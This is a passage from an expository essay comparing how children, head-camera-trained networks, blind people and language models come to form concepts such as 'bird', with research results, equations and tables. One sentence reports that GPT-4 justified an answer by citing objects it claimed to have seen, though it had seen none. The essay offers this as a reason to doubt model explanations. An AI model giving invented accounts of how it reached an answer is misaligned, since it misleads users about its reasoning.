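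The network wrongly linked the word "hand" to sand, because people mostly talked about S's hands when he was playing with sand. A child who hears "bird" only at the kitchen window could in principle make the same kind of mistake, but she can follow her mother's finger to the bird. The network also learned that one word can cover things that look quite different. It linked "stairs" to two separate clusters of pictures, one of indoor wooden stairs and the other of blue outdoor stairs.

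Vong and colleagues conclude that a child could start learning words by simple association, without strong built-in assumptions about what words mean. They estimate that ten to a hundred natural examples were enough for many of the words. The children Xu and Tenenbaum tested needed only three examples, but they were at least three years old and already knew many words.

### Categories that nobody mentioned

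The network could answer questions only about words in the child's transcripts, but it might have formed other categories. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for them in its individual units. They used CLIP to find the word that best described the pictures each unit responded to. Some of these words, such as "rug", were not in the transcripts. They then showed the network four pictures, one of them of a rug, and checked whether the "rug" unit responded most strongly to that picture.

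| Network | Categories named in the speech | Categories not named |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on video and speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Trained on the same child's video only | 77.5% | 78.0% |

Speech made hardly any difference to these scores. The network apparently formed most of the groupings from visual input and then learned names for some of them from speech, much as in the two-stage account of learning a word.

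The scores make the network look better than it is, though, because they cover only categories for which the researchers found a suitable unit, which was less than half of the 200 they looked for. Even a network with random connections seemed to have units for 28% of them. The researchers also chose the units partly by using pictures from the collection they used for the test. And some of the "unnamed" categories are close to named ones. For example, "ceiling fan" counts as unnamed, although "fan" is on the list of named categories. That list has 31 categories, including apples, clocks and chairs, but not birds.

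### Other children, and less repetition

S's family might have been unusually good at talking about what was in front of him. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) therefore used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three children and trained separate networks for each child. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. After watching some of the videos, the researchers suspected that A's network did worse because A's parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

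More speech of the same kind helped only a little. When Vong and Lake trained S's network on about three and a half times as much data as the original, it scored 63.2% on the old test of 22 categories.

Another objection was that the 2024 network went through its shuffled examples up to 400 times, while a child experiences each event once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that differences like this undermine any conclusions about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* with BabyCL, a network that receives S's video once, in order. It divides the video into events about three minutes long, stores some of the earlier material, and mixes it with new material as it learns.

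BabyCL scored 43.4% on the test with S's frames, compared with 57.3% for a network trained in the old way. Without the stored events and extra practice, a single pass scored 27.5%, barely better than guessing. So a network can learn some names from a child's experience in its natural order, but BabyCL's single pass still allowed repetition, because its visual store could hold 60% of the video and the network practised on what it had stored. Reducing the store to 12% lowered the score by about six and a half percentage points. Children also remember what they see, but presumably don't keep exact copies of most of it.

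A larger collection of home video gave the most discouraging result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of recordings from children's head cameras, and both performed near chance on a new test of words and grammar. When trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs, the same kinds of network performed nearly as well as CLIP.

The difference seems to be that people seldom describe what a child is looking at. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely words matched pictures. On a scale where 0 means that real pairs match no better than shuffled ones, captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's recordings 0.01.

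This is more consistent with the results for S than it seems. Vong and colleagues tested common nouns, mostly with frames from the child's own surroundings, whereas the newer test also includes rare words, adjectives and sentences. A network could do well with "ball" in one house and still fail most of the newer test. But children do learn from this kind of speech, so either they start with something that these networks lack, or they get more out of the same scenes by pointing, touching and watching people's faces.

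### Why animals and plants come before birds and fish

Children often seem to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, as when Mandler and McDonough's infants told birds from aeroplanes but not dogs from fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that a network with almost no initial knowledge also learns in this order. An innate idea of an animal could therefore explain the order in children, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

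Their network receives the identity of a living thing, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. It has two layers of connections, which start weak and random. After each prediction, it adjusts them slightly to reduce the error.

Saxe and colleagues broke down the whole table of living things and properties into separate patterns, each of which corresponds to a distinction, such as animals against plants. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If $a(t)$ is how much of the pattern the network has learned by time $t$, then

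$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is a small starting value and $\tau$ now sets the speed of learning. The network has learned nearly all of the pattern after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{a_0}.$$

Stronger patterns therefore take less time.

One of the researchers' examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Each has three properties, sharing two with its closest relative and one with each of the others. The squared strength of the distinction between animals and plants is $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$, so $s \approx 1.73$. Between the canary and the salmon, it is $3 - 2 = 1$, so $s = 1$. With $a_0 = 0.01$, the equation gives these results.

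| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Animal or plant: share learned | Canary or salmon: share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

The broad distinction is stronger because it helps predict properties of all four living things, while the finer one concerns only two. If the table included many kinds of bird and fish, the distinction between birds and fish would come between the two. An earlier, more complicated network that Saxe and colleagues describe separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual kinds.

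This order depends on the network having more than one layer of connections, as well as on the data. In a network with only one layer, the share of a pattern learned by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, however strong the pattern is, so the network learns broad and fine distinctions at the same pace. The layers are built in, though they have nothing to do with animals.

Like French and colleagues' network, this one starts with properties that the researchers chose. The theory also describes slow learning over many examples, so it doesn't explain how three-month-olds can separate cats from dogs after a dozen photographs, though it is consistent with that finding. It doesn't predict which names children learn first, because that also depends on which words adults use.

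### What the networks start with

None of these networks starts with the concept of a bird, but all have some assumptions built in. Orhan and Lake name two general ones in the design of their network: large patterns are made of smaller ones, and a thing is the same wherever it appears in the picture. The training method, DINO, rewards similar outputs for differently cropped copies of a frame, which in effect adds the assumption that cropping doesn't change what a picture shows.

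The training method can greatly affect how well a network recognises objects. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared networks trained on video from the same child. With a simple classifier added, a DINO network recognised which of 12 kinds of object was in a video 81% of the time. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of video clips was right 33% of the time. The networks differed in other ways too; DINO, for example, learned from still frames. But both learned from the same child's experience, so a low score for one network can't show that the information was missing.

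Vong and Lake (2020), in *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs*, point out that when a network learns to match words with frames, treating all other pairings as mismatches slightly favours one name for each thing. If a father says "bird" on Monday and "pigeon" on Tuesday, the training pushes Monday's frame away from Tuesday's word. The networks also learn from transcripts, so unlike a baby, they don't have to work out where one word ends and the next begins.

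The results therefore count mainly against the claim that children need specific built-in knowledge to start learning. Orhan and Lake suggest that children may not need an innate tendency to group things by kind. They suggest the same about an innate ability to pick out objects, but leave that question open because their networks did this imperfectly. They also note that brains probably can't use the networks' method of adjusting connections. If brains learn less efficiently, children may need more built in. On the other hand, children may need less built in because they can explore, for example by walking around a pigeon or chasing it, while a network only gets the recording.

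Children do bring different preferences to the task, at least by school age. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a network. Each learner saw six pairs of imaginary objects, with names for one, three or all six of the pairs. The table gives the scores for the easier pairs, in which the important feature stood out.

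| What defined the category | Children, one pair named | Children, six pairs named | Network, one pair named | Network, six pairs named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Size | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |

Shape was easy for the children and size was hard, but the reverse was true of the network. Across the whole experiment, extra names helped the network but didn't reliably help the children. The network had the advantage of being trained on whether the two objects in each unnamed pair were of the same kind, which nobody told the children. The children, though, had spent at least five years looking at things and learning words, so their preference for shape could come from experience, and the comparison can't show that it is innate. A preference for shape would help a child recognise a new sparrow as a bird, but perhaps not a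 penguin.

No test required these networks to choose between a penguin and a bat. Vong and colleagues drew the wrong answers from other categories in their set, so a network could pick out the bird without having learned the category's boundaries. It might also have learned nothing about birds as a kind, because most of what people know about birds' eggs and bones isn't visible in a video of someone's living room, though it is plentiful in the text from which language models learn.

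The names still came from people. In the 2024 experiment, they came from speech addressed to S, and the shuffled version shows that the network couldn't have learned them without it. We can't tell from the later study of three children whether parents or other children were the better source, because the transcription software was poor at distinguishing speakers. Vong and Lake kept everything it transcribed, including whatever the children said.

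## Where do language models get their concepts, and do they have teachers or peers?

A language model trained only on text can learn that birds lay eggs and that bats are mammals, but it has never seen either animal. The closest human comparison is people who have been blind from birth. They haven't seen these animals either, and much of what they know about how animals look must come from other people. Unlike the model, though, they can touch a feather or hear a pigeon.

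### What blind people know about how animals look

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the names into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers worked out how often each pair of animals shared a pile and correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores to short descriptions that different people agreed on.

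| Property | How easy it was to describe | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mostly remembered sighted people's descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that a robin has them without hearing one described. This doesn't work for colour, since animals of different kinds, such as swans, sheep and polar bears, can all be white.

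The blind participants' mistakes fit this account. Half of them said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The blind participants did well with bats, judging them to have the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

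The group averages make the agreement look closer than it was for individuals. A blind person's texture piles correlated with the sighted group's at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.74 for a sighted person's.

The argument about colour also has a problem, because people may seldom mention what is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. People say "white elephant" because they don't need to say "grey elephant". Someone who learned entirely from descriptions would therefore do badly on colour too. This undermines the main argument against learning from descriptions, though it doesn't explain the giraffe.

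Ostarek and colleagues also object that inference from kinds can't be the full explanation, because a blind person must first learn the kinds, probably from what people say. Kim and colleagues agree that language matters, and in *Reply to Ostarek et al.* (2019) they deny only that counting which words occur together is a useful way to learn from it. So both sides think other people supply much of the knowledge. In the terms used here, other people tell a blind child that an ostrich is a bird (the boundary) and that birds have feathers (kind knowledge), and she can work out that ostriches have feathers.

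Inferring a thing's properties from its kind helps less in telling one bird from another. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that when blind and sighted people judged how similar two things were, they agreed least about pairs of birds, such as a crow and a dove.

### Learning from neighbouring words

A learner can get more from word statistics than one might expect. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used a simple algorithm that learns about a word by predicting the words around it. The algorithm has no built-in mechanism for inference, but its similarity scores for pairs of animals correlated with how people had sorted them. It also learned some of the biological relationships between the animals, which a blind person would need to infer an animal's appearance from its kind.

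Kim and colleagues answered in *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the algorithm on every property. The algorithm also made mistakes that people don't, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Kim and colleagues think a model would do better if it made inferences as people do. A person who is told that "florbs" are birds knows that florbs have wings, without having to hear "florbs" and "wings" together.

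Language models have improved a lot since then. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. All three gave higher estimates for objects whose purpose makes colour useful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects such as an instruction manual. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual blind and sighted people at 0.5 on average, while blind people's answers correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59.

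The researchers also compared objects in pairs of the same shape, such as the two books. GPT-4 agreed with blind people at 0.60, but with sighted people at only 0.23, on how much more colourful one object was than the other. That might mean GPT-4 and blind people have learned similar things from language. But there were only 30 pairs, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals by citing what "most I've seen" look like, although it had seen none. A sighted person might well have written that sentence, which is a reason not to treat a model's explanations as evidence of how it reached an answer.

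### Do models group birds as people do?

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took the vectors for 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, and had a program sort them into clusters. They compared the clusters with the 34 categories the psychologists had used. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the more than 40 models averaged about 0.55, using each model's best layer. A model's size made little difference to its score. BERT, a model from 2018, scored 0.60 in a version with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

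Shani and colleagues say that the models capture the boundaries of human categories, but their test mainly measures grouping, which here mostly means separating birds from furniture and fruit. One of the lists they used, from 1973, includes "bat" as an atypical bird, so a model could have gained credit for wrongly grouping bats with birds.

The models did worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close the vector for "robin" was to the vector for "bird", using the cosine of the angle between them,

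$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model's vectors reflected human typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most of the models that generate text, the order of these similarities correlated with people's ratings at less than 0.15. BERT managed 0.38. Rosch's ratings of birds and Uyeda and Mandler's didn't match perfectly either, but they came much closer.

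The vectors in this test represent single words before the model has processed any context, and a model need not store typicality as closeness to the category's name. The test therefore doesn't show that a language model would call a penguin a typical bird if asked. Shani and colleagues also needed the models' internal vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information efficiently while people keep richer, less efficient concepts. Their score for a set of categories is

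$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where lower is better. $I(X;C)$ is how many bits an item's category tells you about which item it is. With four animals in two pairs, for example, knowing the pair narrows four possibilities to two, which is one bit. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The clusters from the models scored better than the human categories. But $D$ depends on the models' vectors, and the clustering program works by making exactly this kind of distance small. The human categories were never designed to do that, so the comparison says little about whether human concepts are inefficient.

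### Owls, birds and animals

A model's vectors also reflect that birds are animals. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that a model represents "bird" as the direction for "animal" plus a second direction at right angles to it. With just two numbers, "bird" could be $(1, 1)$ and "fish" $(1, -1)$. The first number makes both animals, and changing the second turns a bird into a fish without affecting that. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method from Park's group works only for concepts whose names are a single token, the unit in which a model processes text.

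Such an arrangement looks as if the model had a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that it needn't have one. They start from how often two words occur near each other, compared with chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each word appearing. $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Nava and Wyart found that $M_{ij}$ falls steadily with the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. "Bird" is two steps from "fish", through "animal", and four steps from "tree" in their example.

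The curve they fitted gives about 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 at two steps and 0.01 at four. For the four words "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower", the split between animals and plants has a strength of $1.97 + 0.17 - 0.01 - 0.01 \approx 2.1$, and the split between birds and fish has a strength of $1.97 - 0.17 = 1.8$. Saxe and colleagues' example of the canary and the salmon uses the same kind of sum, and there too the broad distinction is stronger. Nava and Wyart prove that the order holds for larger hierarchies and confirm it in word2vec, a simple method that learns from neighbouring words. They also find the same pattern in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

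So a learner can pick up the hierarchy from which words people use together. But people may mention birds and fish together because they already think of both as animals. A model that learns the hierarchy from people's words is like a child who copies its parents, and its success doesn't explain how anyone came to group animals that way.

Models trained on different material could help here if they ended up with similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is happening, even between models trained on pictures and models trained on text. They checked whether two models represent the same things as similar, for example whether the photographs one model places nearest to a robin match the captions the other places nearest to "a robin". Agreement increased as models became more capable, though it remained far from complete. Both kinds of model may be learning about the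 same world, but people chose which photographs to take and wrote the text. The convergence could therefore come from the birds or from what people notice about them, as could the agreement between Awajún hunters and American students.

### Overhearing, teaching and inheritance

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. This resembles overhearing, because the writers were addressing other people. Tseltal infants similarly seem to learn greetings that nobody says to them.

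Language models train on far more language than children hear. Shani and colleagues examined a model called OLMo at stages of training up to 2.5 trillion tokens. The toddlers recorded in Chicago heard 946 utterances an hour, including speech between other people. If an utterance averages four words and a child listens for twelve hours a day, she hears about 17 million words a year and would need more than 100,000 years to hear as much as OLMo processed. But an infant who overhears someone greet an old woman can also see the woman, while a model trained only on text gets just the words.

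Text contains many explanations that children seldom hear. Mothers reading picture books hardly ever say why two animals are both bats, but such explanations appear in encyclopedias and biology textbooks. Pretraining therefore includes many lessons that were written for people.

Developers usually then fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. This is a little like teaching if people write example answers or rate the model's own. But models probably get their basic groupings before this, from predicting text. Through text prediction alone, the agreement between OLMo's clusters and human categories rose from almost none to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of its 557,000 training steps.

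A person rating a model's answers also knows less about the learner than a parent does. A mother who hears her daughter call a goose "duck" can immediately show her the difference. Someone rating an answer about geese sees only that answer, and may approve of it for its tone. The two-year-olds in Banigan and Mervis's experiment needed a demonstration as well as the right name, and a text-only model can't watch one.

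Training a model on the output of a stronger model looks more like vertical transmission, since one generation of models supplies the training data for the next. If the stronger model sometimes calls bats birds, the weaker one may learn to do so too. A child can look at a bat and notice its fur, but a model trained only on another model's text has no separate way to check. A developer can also give the weaker model the exact probabilities that the stronger one assigned to every possible next word, including the ones it didn't choose, which is more detail than any human parent could pass on. Many models trained this way have also learned from human text, perhaps the same text as their teacher, so the teacher resembles an older sibling as much as a parent.

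### Twenty-four copies choose a letter

The closest parallel to peer learning is an experiment in which models had to agree on a name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but didn't mention the group.

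Three of the four models tested had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference in their first round. Flint Ashery and colleagues could see how this happened when agents had only two letters to choose from, M and Q. After one particular pair of failed rounds, an agent chose M 85% of the time. When they swapped the two letters in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. They call the effect a collective bias because it appears only once agents have interacted. But how an agent responds to a given history is a property of the individual model, so it may be simpler to say the model had a bias that didn't show in its first choice. In iterated learning, too, a slight preference can end up deciding what nearly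 everyone in a chain of learners says.

A determined minority could get a group to replace the letter it had settled on, just as the players trained to say "sumo" changed the word that human groups used. The size of the minority needed depended on the letter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspect that the models were reproducing a result they had learned about. Social scientists have written a lot about naming games. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked described a game against a single opponent. The obvious strategy for that game is to stick with the first letter that works,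 but this would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs would stick with different letters. Some groups running Llama 3.1 even switched from a letter they had all adopted to another, with no minority pushing for it.

That is a good answer to the objection that the models were following a script, though a model's description of a game may not reveal what determines its choices. The result is a less impressive example of peers forming concepts, because the letters didn't refer to anything and the agents agreed on a name without a category to go with it. The agreement also existed only in the prompts. The models' parameters never changed, so an agent would lose the agreed name if its five remembered rounds were deleted, whereas a child who learns "duck" from her brother still knows the word the next day. The 24 agents were also copies of one model, unlike children on a playground,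 who come from different families and have different habits.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) came closer by using a game in which the words had to refer to something. Pairs of people, pairs of models, and pairs of one person and one model all developed shared vocabularies. These models, too, had learned human languages before the game began.

### Could anyone raise an AI like a child?

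Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware or the type of network. He thinks few kinds of mind work well, so capable minds will tend to resemble each other. As evidence, he mentions that accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. He concludes that researchers should try to be good parents to their models.

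In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that a rock raised by a loving family will just sit there. When Viteri answers that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes imagines a chess program that wanders around the family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Being in the house doesn't give the program a child's upbringing, because it uses nothing there except the board.

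Byrnes argues that an environment isn't training data until someone specifies what the learner should do with it, for example which results count as errors or rewards. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a model trained to predict a video of her family would learn to predict when *other* people say it. It would ignore a hunger signal of its own, since that wouldn't improve its predictions. Experiments with one child's head-camera recordings support this point, since what a network learned from them seemed to depend heavily on its training method.

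Viteri accepts that a programmer has to build something in, but thinks it can be fairly little. He proposes a "kindergarten phase", in which several language models exchange messages while each trains on text from the internet. He suggests that a model that communicated honestly and efficiently would get more useful messages from the others, and so would predict its own text better. Byrnes objects that children don't start with the internet. If the models do, their humanlike behaviour may come from imitating human writing rather than from interacting with each other.

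Byrnes's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, whose grammar the children at the school in Managua developed without anyone showing it to them. He doubts that networks trained on no human language could do the same. Viteri thinks they could, if they first learned to solve other hard problems and then had a reason to communicate. Neither cites an experiment that tried it. The naming games can't answer the question, because every model in them had learned from human text before it interacted with another model.
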